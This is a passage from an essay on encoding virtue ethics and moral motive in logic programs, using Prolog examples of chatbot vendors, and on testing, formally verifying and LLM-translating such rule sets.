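The framework also separates the cause of a harm from whatever prevents it. This exposes an assumption in the vendor example that many people would dispute, that detailed documentation is enough to prevent hype. Plenty of customers see the advertisements and never open the manual. In his 2025 article, Correa da Silva himself wrote that designers and developers should document their tools, but also that users should receive training and owners should make sure that people have realistic expectations. A critic could add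 training to the program by changing the list of preventive events for hype from `[proper_info]` to `[proper_info, user_training]`. The vendor has trained nobody, so the list is incomplete, hype occurs and the reported YES becomes a NO. The vendor and the critic can then argue about whether a chatbot like this one requires training, which is a much narrower question than whether the vendor is just.

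A vendor still needs a reason to write such a document. Correa da Silva suggests that virtue helps firms last longer, based on what very old businesses have in common. Most of them, he writes, have stable management and values, often through family ownership. They provide things that people value across generations, such as hospitality, healthcare or education, and they look after their workers' quality of life. The research he cites on old firms includes *Values and longevity in family business* (Tàpies and Fernández Moya, 2012), which used samples from Spain, Italy, France and Finland to study which values most influence the longevity of family firms. Tàpies and Fernández Moya note that there are few empirical studies of the topic.

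Traits that surviving firms share are weak evidence about why they survived. Suppose that 70 out of 100 century-old firms have always belonged to one family. To judge whether this helped them, we would need to know what share of the firms founded at the same time that have since closed also belonged to one family. If that share was also 70 per cent, family ownership made no difference. Some of the shared traits may also have little to do with virtue. Travellers needed beds three hundred years ago and still do, which helps an inn to survive whether or not the innkeeper is just. And a firm may treat its workers well because it has been secure for a long time, in which case longevity explains the good conduct. These problems don't affect the program's verdicts, since no clause mentions longevity, but a vendor who adopts the framework in order to last longer has little evidence that it will work.

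## How far virtue and motive can be encoded

Correa da Silva's program returns YES both for a vendor that prices its chatbot fairly only because it hopes to stay in business longer and for one that does so because it cares about its customers. Giving both the same answer is correct if the program is judging permissibility, but a judgment of moral worth should distinguish them. To do that, the program needs facts about why people act, and philosophers disagree about which facts those are.

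### Acting for the right reasons

Suppose three people each run a small business selling a chatbot at the same fair price. Alma doesn't want to exploit her customers. Boris wants his customers to come back. Clara has never thought about why overcharging is wrong, but an adviser she trusts told her that it is, and she wants to do the right thing.

Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits hold similar views, and Fearnley quotes both. For Arpaly, people deserve praise for doing the right thing if they did it for the reasons that make it right. For Markovits, an action has moral worth exactly when the agent's reasons for doing it are the ones that morally justify it. The price is right because it exploits nobody. That was Alma's reason, so she gets credit and Boris doesn't. Clara doesn't seem to get any either, because she acted on the thought that the price was right, not on what makes it right. According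 to *From duty for the right reasons*, Arpaly and Markovits both treat acting for right-making reasons as necessary and sufficient for moral worth.

Paulina Sliwa disagrees, arguing in her 2016 article on moral worth and moral knowledge that an action has moral worth if the agent is concerned to do what is right and knows that the action is right. On this view, Clara gets credit if the advice was good enough to give her that knowledge. Alma gets credit only if she also knows that her price is right and cares about its being right.

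The usual test case is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise because he responds to Jim as a person. Under Sliwa's condition, Huck deserves praise only if he knows, at some level, that helping Jim is right.

Clara's case matters most for companies, since many employees do the right thing because a policy tells them to. A manager who follows an ethics program's verdict without reading the derivation is like these employees. If Markovits is right, staff deserve less credit for what they do as their firm relies more on such a program.

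Critics of the reasons view object that it gives people credit for being right by accident. Suppose Dana keeps her price low so that pensioners can afford the chatbot, and would have done the same even if it had meant secretly selling their data. Her reason is good, but it seems to have led her to do right only by luck. Coates (2021) replies in *Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions* that these actions no longer look accidental once we consider conditional reasons. We can picture such a reason as a rule with conditions, so that affordability counts in favour of a low price only if keeping the price low harms nobody. If Dana's reason has no such condition, it isn't quite the reason that makes the low price right.

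Correa da Silva cites Markovits and Sliwa when he says that actions without justified reasons and the right motivations are immoral, but neither definition supports this. Both definitions cover only right actions that also deserve credit, so an action can fail to meet them because it is wrong or because it is right but done for the wrong reasons. Boris's price is right but set for the wrong reasons.

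The statement would also leave Boris with no moral price to charge. If charging a fair price for profit is immoral, and so is overcharging, then every price is immoral until his motives change, and he cannot change his motives as quickly as he can change a price. W. D. Ross made this point in 1930, arguing that duties concern what we do, not our motives for doing it. A program that advises Boris should therefore report that the fair price is right but that he earns no moral credit for charging it.

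### Two vendors with the same records

Leaving Clara and Dana aside, suppose that Alma and Boris also give their customers the same manual. Their files then look like this:

```
fair_price(alma).     documented(alma).
fair_price(boris).    documented(boris).

right(A) :- fair_price(A), documented(A).
```

No further rules will separate them unless a rule mentions one of them by name. If we swap the two names throughout, the facts stay the same, so whatever a stratified program derives about Alma it also derives about Boris. The file needs a fact that is true of only one of them. A version of Markovits's view could look like this:

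```
makes_right(no_exploitation).
acted_for(alma, no_exploitation).
acted_for(boris, repeat_custom).

worth(A) :- right(A), acted_for(A, R), makes_right(R).
```

The program now assigns moral worth to Alma but not to Boris. Its rule accepts any right-making reason, whereas the rule for Kant's shopkeeper required the motive of duty. To encode Sliwa's view, a programmer would replace the last two conditions with `wants_to_do_right(A)` and `knows_it_is_right(A)`.

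Most people have more than one reason. If Alma also hopes for repeat custom, the rule still gives her worth, and it would do so even if fairness were a tenth of her motivation. A programmer could exclude anybody with a further motive:

```
mixed(A) :- acted_for(A, R), not makes_right(R).
```

Adding `not mixed(A)` to the rule for worth would deny credit to every vendor who also wants to earn a living, which seems too strict. If a person's reasons must also match the moral reasons in strength, the program needs a weight for each reason, and few people could supply those weights honestly.

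To assess virtue as Aristotle does, a program would need a further fact, which is whether the person was tempted to do wrong. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a paper on language models, draws on his point that a virtuous person and a continent one, who wants to do the wrong thing but resists, may act the same way. If Boris wanted to overcharge but held back out of a sense of duty, Kant would give him credit, while Aristotle would rank him below someone who felt no temptation.

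The program's assessment depends entirely on the motive facts, which usually come from the vendor. Boris can type `acted_for(boris, no_exploitation)` as easily as Alma can. Emails and minutes written before anybody expected an assessment would be better evidence than a statement prepared for one.

### Would the vendor still do it at a loss?

Instead of taking Boris's word for it, we can ask what he would do if fairness didn't pay. A counterfactual test of this kind helped to separate means from side effects in the bombing cases. Here the program needs a rule for how each vendor sets prices in different situations:

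```
prices_fairly(boris, S) :- pays(S).
prices_fairly(alma, S) :- situation(S), not ruinous(S).

persists(A) :- prices_fairly(A, pays_now), prices_fairly(A, never_pays).
```

With four situations on file, the first two rules give these results:

| Situation | Alma prices fairly | Boris prices fairly |
|---|---|---|
| A fair price makes money now | yes | yes |
| It loses money now but wins customers who pay later | yes | yes |
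| It costs a little and never pays | yes | no |
| It would bankrupt the business | no | no |

Only the third row distinguishes Alma from Boris. Asking whether a vendor would still price fairly at a loss could easily pick out the second row instead, and Boris would pass that test. Many technology firms sell at a loss for years to gain customers, so a loss alone is weak evidence of motive. The fourth row is also a poor test, because Alma may have staff to pay, and refusing to bankrupt them doesn't show that she was after profit all along.

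The advantage of `persists` is that outsiders can check it. An assessor can look at what Boris charged during a week when his only competitor's service was down. But somebody still has to write the first two rules, and a vendor who has never faced a situation like the third row has left no evidence of how they would act in one. A vendor could also pass the test for a bad reason, such as a stubborn dislike of changing prices.

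Philosophers disagree about whether a counterfactual test measures moral worth. Markovits describes a fanatical dog-lover who risks his life to save strangers, but would have left them if his dog had needed him at the same time. She thinks he still deserves credit, since what he would have done in another situation doesn't change why he acted in this one. Fearnley argues for adding a counterfactual condition to the right-reasons view to make it more unified and intuitive. A careful programmer would keep `worth` and `persists` as separate predicates and treat the second as evidence for the first.

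An assessor can also collect evidence by asking people questions. *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) presents people and language models with seven everyday dilemmas, such as an error in a spreadsheet, and has them rank five responses to each from most to least ethical. For each of five virtues, including justice and temperance, the researchers propose an order of the responses by how well they express it, and they check these orders with an online questionnaire. An assessor could give managers a similar test to see whether they can tell what a just person would do, and Boris probably can.

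### What the label does in the chatbot program

Correa da Silva's program has no separate fact about motive, only the label `justice`, which every action carries, even the self-centred strategy.

It would be natural to correct such labels, but in this program an honest label can improve the verdict on a dishonest vendor. Take the vendor with aggressive marketing and no documentation. With everything filed under justice, hype occurs and the answer is NO. Now suppose the vendor admits that the marketing was for profit:

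```
action(chatbot, vendor, profit, aggressive_marketing).
```

The rule for justice checks only for harms whose causes carry the label `justice`. The marketing no longer does, so Prolog finds no hype, and the answer becomes YES. Working through the clauses by hand gives this result for both the original rule for justice and the repaired one. The program makes the opposite mistake if the vendor writes the documentation to avoid lawsuits and files it under `prudence`. It then ignores the documentation and reports hype that the documentation has prevented.

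Whether customers have false expectations doesn't depend on why the vendor advertised, so the rules for harm should ignore the label:

```
happened(P, A, E) :- event(P, A, V, E).

actualHarm(P, A, hype) :-
    happened(P, A, product_push),
    not happened(P, A, proper_info).
```

The rule for misuse changes in the same way, and the label is also removed from `exists` and the conditions that use it. The label then affects only whether the distribution and the fair price count towards justice.

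Another difficulty is that Correa da Silva uses the same implication arrow for causes, justifications and motivations, and says that the conclusion of a clause shows which one is meant. In the rule from `distribution` to `availability`, the arrow means that distribution causes availability. In the rule from a cardinal virtue to Virtue, he intends it to mean that Virtue motivates the cardinal virtue. But the computer treats both arrows as "if" and chains the rules together.

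Causes form chains, but motives usually don't. Suppose the fair price drives a rival out of business:

```
event(P, A, V, rival_closes) :- event(P, A, V, fair_price).
```

When the vendor's fair price is labelled `justice` and causes the rival to close, the program labels the closure `justice` too, as if the vendor had ruined its competitor for the sake of fairness. The vendor may not have foreseen the closure. A programmer can avoid this error by writing separate predicates for causation and motive, such as `causes(E1, E2)` and `acted_for(A, D, R)`, and adding no rule that passes a motive from a cause to its effect.

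### One virtue or all of them

The program derives Virtue from any single cardinal virtue, and the example defines only justice. The ancient Stoics would have accepted this inference because, according to Diogenes Laertius, they held that whoever has one virtue has them all. That doesn't help the vendor, who on their view could not really be just without also being temperate, prudent and persevering.

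The trouble is that the program's test for justice is much weaker than real justice. A vendor passes if the chatbot is available at a fair price without certain harms, and plenty of intemperate people could manage that. A Stoic would say that such a vendor was never just. To respect the doctrine, a programmer could require all four:

```
virtue(P, A) :-
    cardinal(P, A, prudence), cardinal(P, A, perseverance),
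    cardinal(P, A, temperance), cardinal(P, A, justice).
```

With this rule, the vendor in the example gets a NO because the program cannot derive the other three virtues. Someone would have to decide what temperance requires of a chatbot vendor, which may be a useful exercise for a firm that markets its products carelessly.

Even four tests would not capture what the Stoics meant by virtue. They thought that only the Sage, a perfectly wise person, has virtue, and Seneca suggested that one might appear every five hundred years, like the phoenix. *Stoic Ethics for Artificial Agents* (2017), a position paper, proposes judging AI systems partly by whether they have characteristics corresponding to the Stoic virtues, and discusses the Sage as an ideal. The ideal may be useful, but no vendor would pass a test that required meeting it.

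The Stoics also held that everything an unwise person does is in some sense a mistake. This is the best support for Correa da Silva's harsh statement about motives, and he should have cited it instead of Markovits and Sliwa. But the Stoics had a milder category, the appropriate act, which anybody can perform. Cicero explains that returning a deposit is an appropriate act, while returning it *justly* is a perfect one. A program that reported appropriate acts and made no claim about Virtue would be faithful to Stoicism and give Boris a useful answer.

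### The motive of a company

Alma and Boris own their businesses, so their reasons are the reasons for the price. In a company, it is harder to say whose reasons count. Suppose three directors vote for a fair price, one because it is fair, one because it will bring repeat business, and one because she thinks the law requires it. The vote is unanimous, but no motive has a majority. If the minutes record only "to maintain customer trust", that may not have been any director's reason.

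The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation can have its own intentions, which come from its internal rules for making decisions. On this view, we should look at which reasons affect decisions under the company's procedures. If the pricing policy caps the margin on every product, and managers need the board's consent to exceed it, fairness has some influence whoever is in charge. If the policy sets no cap and managers' bonuses depend on margins, profit has that influence instead. This is probably the best account for a logic program, because policies and bonus schemes are written down and a programmer can encode them as the rules for `prices_fairly`. The account fails if nobody follows the written policy.

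Knowledge is also a problem, because some logics assume that agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, whose work on virtue comes up below, grant that this is false of ordinary people, but think it brings a model closer to how organisations reason. Their claim about organisations seems doubtful. Suppose the sales team knows that the advertisements exaggerate, and the legal team knows that such exaggeration is illegal, but the teams never talk. The logic implies that the company believes it is breaking the law. A court might reasonably treat the company as though it knew, but it would be odd to say that the company acted on a belief that no employee held.

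### The argument that virtue has no code

John McDowell argued in 1979 that no set of rules can capture what a virtuous person knows. However carefully a code was written, applying it mechanically would sometimes give a plainly wrong answer. Virtuous people recognise these cases because they notice what matters in a situation, and McDowell thinks they do this without applying a hidden rule. His argument goes further than the point about open texture, which concerned cases where it is unclear whether a word applies, because he holds that a rule can clearly apply and still give the wrong answer.

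Rosalind Hursthouse agrees that virtue ethics gives no mechanical procedure, but she thinks that it does give rules. As Stenseke (2021), in *Artificial virtuous agents*, explains, each virtue yields an instruction such as "do what is courageous" and each vice a prohibition such as "don't be greedy". The second kind is easy to write:

```
forbidden(D) :- greedy(D).
```

The rule is correct but nearly useless by itself, because it leaves the user to decide what is greedy. Hursthouse thinks people learn to judge this through experience and moral training. The program could return its answer with a proviso, as the British Nationality Act program did with "good character".

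In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used this line of thought to make two arguments against autonomous weapons. The first is that moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules and machines can only follow rules, so machines cannot replace human moral judgement. The second is that even a machine that always chose correctly would not be acting for the right reasons, because it has no reasons of its own.

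The second argument doesn't affect a program that assesses people, because the program can draw conclusions about Boris's motives without having any of its own. The first argument does, because if McDowell is right, any encoding of justice will sometimes give the wrong verdict on a vendor, however many clauses are added. Rules can still be useful, since a rule against hiding known defects may be right in nearly every case a firm will meet. But the risk of a wrong verdict is a reason to let a person overrule the program, and to ask for their grounds when they do.

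Stenseke rejects the premise that machines only follow rules, at least in the sense the argument needs. A neuron follows a very simple rule, firing fully or not at all, yet some 86 billion of them make up a brain that can act virtuously. A large artificial network could similarly behave in ways that no simple rule describes. This is a fair reply for neural networks, but it doesn't help a logic program. One could in principle write out a network as an enormous set of numerical rules, but nobody could read them, and readability is the main reason for using logic.

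### Leaving motive out

In *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, Bench-Capon (2019) asks only for "weakly ethical" agents, which behave in ways that we would consider ethical in a human being. This definition deliberately excludes mental states and motivation, and any moral sophistication belongs to the designers.

He then defines some virtues and vices as preferences between needs, using Abraham Maslow's five levels. Level 1 holds food and other bodily needs, followed by safety, belonging, esteem and self-fulfilment. People are selfish if they put a need of their own ahead of somebody else's more basic need. They are altruistic if they do the reverse. If they give up a more basic need of their own for someone else's less basic one, they are sacrificial, which is admirable but not required. The first definition fits on one line:

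```
selfish(A) :- prefers(A, own(M), others(N)), N < M.
```

A vendor that keeps its launch date for prestige (level 4) at the expense of users' safety (level 2) is selfish under this rule. Nobody has to enter "selfish" by hand, and people can often establish what a firm preferred from what it did and knew.

Bench-Capon's example of the ant and the grasshopper shows that the definitions alone can't always determine which virtue or vice an act shows. An ant works all summer while a grasshopper plays, and in winter the grasshopper begs for food. If the ant refuses and uses the surplus for a feast, it puts its own need for belonging (level 3) ahead of the grasshopper's need for food (level 1), which is selfish. But Bench-Capon thinks that refusing can also be just, as punishment for a summer of idleness, and that feeding the grasshopper once or twice can show tolerance. A program needs the history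 of the case and a ranking of justice and tolerance to choose between these descriptions, and he leaves that ranking to the designer.

This reply to the argument about codes works for limited purposes. Designers can build machines that behave acceptably without settling what virtue is. But Alma and Boris have made the same choices, so if we leave out motive, we must judge them alike. We can then say whether they acted well, but not who deserves credit.

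### Virtue as love of the good

Thomas Hurka's theory puts attitudes back in. Virtue, in his account, is loving what is good or hating what is bad, and vice is the reverse. Virtues are themselves good and vices bad, so the definition applies to its own results, and loving somebody's love of fairness is good too. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, call this ingenious but say it isn't clear how to automate it. The recursive part, at least, takes only four rules:

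```
good(love(X)) :- good(X).      bad(love(X)) :- bad(X).
good(hate(X)) :- bad(X).       bad(hate(X)) :- good(X).

good(fair_dealing).            bad(fraud).
```

Given the query `good(love(hate(fraud)))`, Prolog removes one layer at a time, reaches the fact about fraud and answers yes. A query for *every* good thing would never finish, because the rules generate ever more deeply nested attitudes, but an assessor doesn't need to run one. Someone has to find out what people love before the program can assess their attitudes. If Alma loves fair dealing and Boris loves only money, the program can derive that her attitude is good but cannot derive anything about his.

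### Learning virtue from exemplars

Govindarajulu and colleagues chose a different theory, Linda Zagzebski's exemplarism. People used the word "water" correctly long before they knew its chemistry, because they could point to some. Zagzebski thinks we understand "honesty" in a similar way, by pointing to people we admire and then studying what they are like. If she is right, a program could learn a virtue without starting from a definition of it.

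The theory is written in a logic with operators for what agents believe, desire and intend at a given time. It measures how good an event is by its utility. For an event at time *t*, this is the total value of the states the event starts minus the total value of the states it ends, summed over each moment up to some horizon. If an honest answer starts a state worth 2 a day and ends one worth 1 a day, and the horizon is three days away, the answer has a utility of 3 × (2 − 1) = 3.

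The other definitions build on this:

- **Admiration.** One agent admires another's action if the first is pleased and believes that the other agent performed the action earlier and that its utility was positive. Nobody can admire themselves.
- **Exemplar.** Somebody is an exemplar for a learner who has admired them at least *n* times.
- **Trait.** An agent has a trait if they performed the same type of action in at least *m* situations. The trait links the action to a general description that covers all of those situations.
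- **Learning.** A learner who believes that an exemplar has a trait adopts it, and from then on performs the action whenever the general description fits.
- **Virtue.** A virtuous person is an exemplar for at least *n* agents, and a virtue is a trait that at least *n* virtuous people have.

The program finds the general description through anti-unification, which compares expressions and replaces the parts that differ with a variable. From "when talking with Jack, be honest" and "when talking with Jill, be honest", it gets "when talking with anyone, be honest". Two examples are enough, far fewer than most machine learning needs.

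The group added these definitions to ShadowProver, an automated theorem prover, and tested them on a small market. A seller accurately describes one new item and one old one. An observer learns this trait and, when asked about a third item, describes it accurately too. The prover took 3.6 seconds. The test shows that the definitions can run and that a learned trait can guide a new action. It doesn't show that the program can recognise a good person, because the input already included the fact that the observer regarded the seller as an exemplar.

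An observer with this trait states what they believe about an item if they also believe that saying so has positive utility. This is not quite honesty, because a seller with the trait would have no reason to mention a defect if the news would do more harm than good. *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (2018), an earlier paper by the same researchers, gives a version without the utility condition, in which the seller reports the item's state. That version is closer to what most people mean by honesty.

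The earlier paper also has a better definition of a trait. It requires that the agent had alternatives and chose this type of action in a large fraction of the situations. The later definition only counts successes. With *m* set at 3, a seller who tells the truth to three customers and lies to ninety-seven has the trait of honesty. (The same seller has the trait of dishonesty.)

Two of the printed formulas don't match the text around them. The text defines a virtue as a trait of virtuous people, but the formula leaves out "virtuous", so any habit that enough people share would qualify. The formula for an exemplar uses a symbol that normally means "exactly *n*", and on that reading a person with more than *n* admirable acts would not be an exemplar. Both formulas are easy to correct, but the corrected definition of virtue would still include morally irrelevant habits that admired people share,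 such as drinking coffee before meeting customers if every admired seller does so.

Stenseke objects that the definition of admiration makes the theory consequentialist, since an action is admirable only if its results are good. The definition also requires the agent to be pleased at a certain time, without specifying about what, so an observer who enjoyed their lunch and noted a useful action would count as admiring the action. *Functional Emotion Without Character* points out that Aristotle distinguished emotions partly by what they are about, and a better formula would include what the pleasure is about.

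Boris benefits from both gaps. His fair price has good results and pleases people, so they will admire him as much as they admire Alma, and he will become an exemplar. The logic has operators for desire and intention that could be used to distinguish him from Alma, but the definition of admiration doesn't use them.

### Agents that learn by reward

Stenseke's own proposal doesn't start from exemplars. He takes the Greek idea of *eudaimonia*, or flourishing, and treats it as the reward in a learning system. The designer chooses what the agent strives for, such as praise from others, and a number records how much of it the agent has gained. A situation then passes through several parts of the agent:

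1. One network classifies the situation and decides which virtue it calls for.
2. The network for that virtue, say courage, chooses an action.
3. After the action, another network classifies the outcome.
4. The reward system works out whether the agent is now closer to its goal.
5. If it is, the learning system strengthens the tendency that produced the action, and if not, it weakens it.

In the simplest version, each virtue is a single artificial neuron that multiplies its input by a weight, and the agent acts if the result passes a threshold. For courage, a very low weight is cowardice and a very high one is recklessness, so the agent has to learn a weight in between, which corresponds to Aristotle's middle way. An agent can also copy an exemplar, which Stenseke defines as another agent that has the same goal and is more successful at reaching it.

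The 2021 paper describes this design without building it. Stenseke later tested a version in simulations with a hundred agents that had to cross bridges to find food. They could lie or tell the truth about where the food was, rescue drowning agents or ignore them, and share food or keep it. Selfish agents, rewarded only for their own survival, died more often than agents that didn't learn at all. Agents with a mixture of selfish and selfless rewards did best, with a death rate about 25 per cent below that of the non-learning agents. Copying exemplars lowered the mixed agents' death rate slightly further but raised the selfish agents' by about a third, which makes sense because selfish agents copy whichever agent has been most successfully selfish.

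The simulations show that useful dispositions can emerge from rewards, and that the result depends heavily on which reward the designer picks. They are weaker support for Stenseke's reply about codes. A simulated agent attempts a rescue if its courage is greater than the strength of the current, and that is a rule:

```
rescues(A) :- courage(A, C), current(S), C > S.
```

Learning sets the number C, and a person wrote the rest. Larger networks might learn something that nobody could write down this briefly, but Stenseke acknowledges that people may then be unable to find out why an agent behaved badly.

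Another group of agents learned from praise and blame. They died less often than agents that did not learn, and they told the truth and rescued others because this earned approval. Aristotle thought that people who defend their city for honour come close to true courage but do not have it. Like Boris, these agents act well for a reward, though theirs is praise rather than profit.

### Derived, declared and disputed

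A program can derive whether a price meets a stated standard, which harms followed, whether a firm put its own lesser need ahead of a customer's more basic one, and whether it kept its prices when they were no longer profitable. Most of the evidence for these is in records that outsiders can inspect. People have to declare a vendor's reasons, what she loves, and what counts as greedy, and the program can only draw conclusions from those declarations. Philosophers still dispute whether Clara deserves credit, whether it matters what Boris would have done in a worse year, whether anybody can be just without being temperate, and whether a company has motives at all.

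An assessor can report separately on whether a decision meets the standard and whether the person deserves credit for it. For Alma, the program might report that her price and documentation meet the standard, and that she deserves credit if she set the price for her customers' sake and if Markovits is right about moral worth. It would tell Boris only that his price and documentation meet the standard, which is enough for him to know that he may go on selling.

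## Checking the program, its translation and its facts

Boris now has a report that his price and documentation meet the standard. He can rely on it if three conditions hold, each of which needs a separate check: the program does what its programmer intended, the programmer understood the standard, and the facts on file are true.

### Testing the rules

Suppose a school is thinking of buying a chatbot that tutors pupils. Its standard allows useful products unless they collect pupils' data without the parents' consent or show advertisements to children. A programmer writes this:

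```
may_buy(P) :- useful(P), not objection(P).
objection(P) :- collects_data(P), not consent(P).
objection(P) :- shows_adverts(P), for_children(P).
consent(P) :- signed(parents, Form).

useful(tutor).      collects_data(tutor).
shows_ads(tutor).   for_children(tutor).
```

The query `may_buy(tutor)` returns no, which is right, since nobody has asked the parents. (Running this requires declaring the predicates as dynamic.) But the program has two faults, and a few changes to the facts expose them.

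The simplest test is to delete one fact at a time and repeat the query. Deleting `collects_data(tutor)` changes the answer to yes, although children would still see the advertisements. The rule about advertisements never applies because it uses the name `shows_adverts`, while the fact uses `shows_ads`.

Another useful check is to add facts that should not change the answer. Suppose the parents sign a form for a museum trip, and the school records `signed(parents, museum_trip)`. The answer becomes yes again, because the consent rule accepts any form. Changing the rule's condition to `signed(parents, P)` limits the rule to forms about the product.

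A tester who puts the derivation into plain English would notice this fault too. In English, the derivation is that the school may buy the tutor because it is useful and there is no objection, that there is no objection about data because the parents consented, and that they consented because they signed a form about a museum. *PrologMCP* (Mensfelt, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets language models use Prolog and can display derivations as trees, including those of failed queries. Failed queries matter here because a "yes" often depends on the program failing to find an objection.

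Deleting facts one at a time can also make a good rule look useless. Once the programmer has fixed both faults, the tutor faces two objections, so deleting only `collects_data` or only `shows_ads` leaves the answer at no. Each rule therefore needs a test case where no other rule gives the same verdict. For a small program, a computer can run every case. The school's standard depends on five yes-or-no questions, so it has 32 cases.

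Some faults show up without test cases. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, convert rules into a diagram and trace what follows from each starting point. They look for conditions that nothing can satisfy, conclusions that lead nowhere, and contradictory, circular or redundant rules. This would catch the misspelt advertisements but not the museum form, because the consent rule has all its connections. It might also miss a rule like the chatbot program's misuse rule, which never changes a verdict but doesn't duplicate any other rule.

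### Experts who fail their own test

Dyoub and Lisi also compare a program with a second version that domain experts help to write. Their example is a care robot whose patient refuses medicine. The robot works out the level of risk from the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition, then accepts the refusal, tries again later or tries again at once. The rules are fuzzy, like those for opening the curtains, but each also has a certainty factor. The degree of a conclusion is the degree of the rule's weakest condition multiplied by this factor.

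The robot's rules had no structural errors, but unlike the experts' version, they left out the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. Dyoub and Lisi added this consideration and the experts' rule that used it. GenEth's test against ethicists compared only verdicts, so it might have missed a gap like this if none of its questions had depended on long-term consequences.

The experts also supplied two test cases. In one, the illness is severe to degree 0.9 and the patient's mental condition is bad to degree 0.8. The experts expect high risk to score above 0.7, and the program gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so it passes. In the other, the illness is moderately severe (0.9), the mental condition is good (0.8) and the long-term consequences are moderate (0.8). The experts expect "try again later" to score above 0.7, but Dyoub and Lisi calculate 0.64 and conclude that the robot's model still contains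 errors.

By this stage, however, the robot's rules and certainty factors are the same as the experts'. The experts' rules therefore fail the experts' test, and they would fail it for any patient. The degree of low risk is at most 0.8, and the rule for trying again later multiplies it by 0.8, so the result is at most 0.64. (For the patient in the test it should be 0.512, but the published calculation leaves out the last multiplication.) The other route to "try again later", through medium risk, gives at most 0.56. Correcting the robot to match the experts' rules will not help, so the experts need to change either a certainty factor or the threshold.

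### What a proof covers

Tests cover only the cases that somebody tries, whereas in formal verification a computer proves that a property holds in every case a model allows. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applies formal verification to a robot with a "consequence engine", which predicts the outcomes of the available actions and selects the most ethical one. The aim was to check that these selections were correct.

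In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) proved that an agent with a given ethical policy chooses, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan". But if the policy ranks the plans badly, the agent will reliably choose a bad one. If the agent has false beliefs, it may choose wrongly even under a good policy. The available plans are also only those on file, which may not include a recall.

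Deciding what to prove is also hard. Dennis and Fisher (2024) point out that some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution, and they argue that asking stakeholders for their values isn't enough to guarantee that a system is correct.

In *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, Priya and Rao (2025) verify systems that people already use. Their logic combines operators for obligation and permission with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until", so it can express a requirement such as "the system must always be fair". They applied it to COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants in the United States will reoffend, and to a system that predicts loan approvals. Using an automated theorem prover, they found that both systems violated some important fairness and non-discrimination properties and satisfied others. Their method also produces counterexamples that people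 can examine.

A theorem prover uses whichever definition of fairness the programmer enters, so these results hold only relative to that definition. COMPAS is a famous case of disagreement about which definition to use. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Researchers then proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect predictor can be fair in both of these ways.

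The wording of a property matters too. In one of Priya and Rao's examples, a system with gender among its inputs should not explicitly base decisions on it. A lender could satisfy this property while still basing decisions on job titles that mostly women hold. The word "always" also makes a property difficult to verify from data. Past cases can't establish that a system will be fair to next year's applicants, though a single unfair case is enough to refute "always fair".

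### When a language model writes the rules

Language models can now translate a standard from English into rules, and the resulting programs usually run. In Ishay and Lee's system, a model writes an ASP program, a solver runs it, and the model reads the output and either accepts or revises the program. The tasks include logic puzzles, sudoku variants, planning problems and reasoning with exceptions. Average accuracy over five models was 54.6 per cent without revisions and 78.0 per cent with them. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 93.9 per cent. These models are more than a year old, and current ones would probably do better.

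The remaining errors are more informative than the averages. For the puzzles and sudoku, Ishay and Lee counted the faults in the final programs of the four models that reason before they answer:

| Fault | Without revisions | With revisions |
|---|---|---|
| The program has a syntax error | 360 | 18 |
| It runs too long | 17 | 9 |
| It has no answer set | 116 | 104 |
| It runs and gives a wrong answer | 117 | 127 |

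Revision removed nearly all the syntax errors, which the solver reports. It did not reduce the number of programs that ran but gave a wrong answer, because those produce no error message. The models also could not reliably find these mistakes themselves. Depending on the model, between 5 and 37 per cent of the outputs it accepted as correct were wrong.

Leaving out a constraint was a common mistake. In sudoku this leads to a wrong grid, which anybody can check against the puzzle, but in an ethical standard it removes a prohibition, so the program permits more than it should without any sign of an error. More documentation doesn't necessarily help. The reasoning models left out 46 constraints without a guide to ASP, 66 with a long guide, and 32 with a guide about an eighth as long.

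Mensfelt and colleagues report higher accuracy on simpler problems. Their puzzles consist of facts about people and animals and rules such as "if someone is not dull then they are kind". Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 translated 400 of these into Prolog, and the answers were all correct. Without Prolog, GPT-4.1 got only 76 per cent right. On 200 harder cases with "not", the translations gave accuracies of 100 and 99 per cent, compared with 95 and 94 per cent for reasoning models that answered directly. (The correct answer to all 200 is "false", which Prolog may also return if the translator has left out a fact, so they are a weak test of translation.)

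The prompts told the models exactly what "not" meant. In these puzzles, the condition "Charlie is not dull" holds if the initial facts don't state that he is dull, even if the rules imply it. Ordinary Prolog would check the rules as well. A product standard can have the same ambiguity. Suppose a firm may sell a tested product if it has no known defect:

```
leaks(app).   tested(app).
defective(P) :- leaks(P).

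sellable_1(P) :- tested(P), not defective(P).
sellable_2(P) :- tested(P), not reported_defective(P).
```

The app leaks, which is a defect, but nobody has filed a defect report. The first version of the rule prohibits the sale and the second allows it. Both run without errors, and each is a possible reading of "known". Mensfelt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly check whether a text and a program have the same meaning, so developers rely on indirect checks, such as whether the program gives the expected answers. For a standard, somebody has to write those answers, because it doesn't come with an answer key as a puzzle does.

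Before they see any code, the people responsible for the standard should describe some cases and give their verdicts, with a case on each side of every exception. Two translators can then work separately, and a computer can search for cases in which their programs disagree. Here it would find a product that leaks but has no defect report, and the firm could then decide what "known" means. Agreement between the programs is less informative than disagreement, because both translators may have misread the standard in the same way, particularly if they are copies of the same language model.

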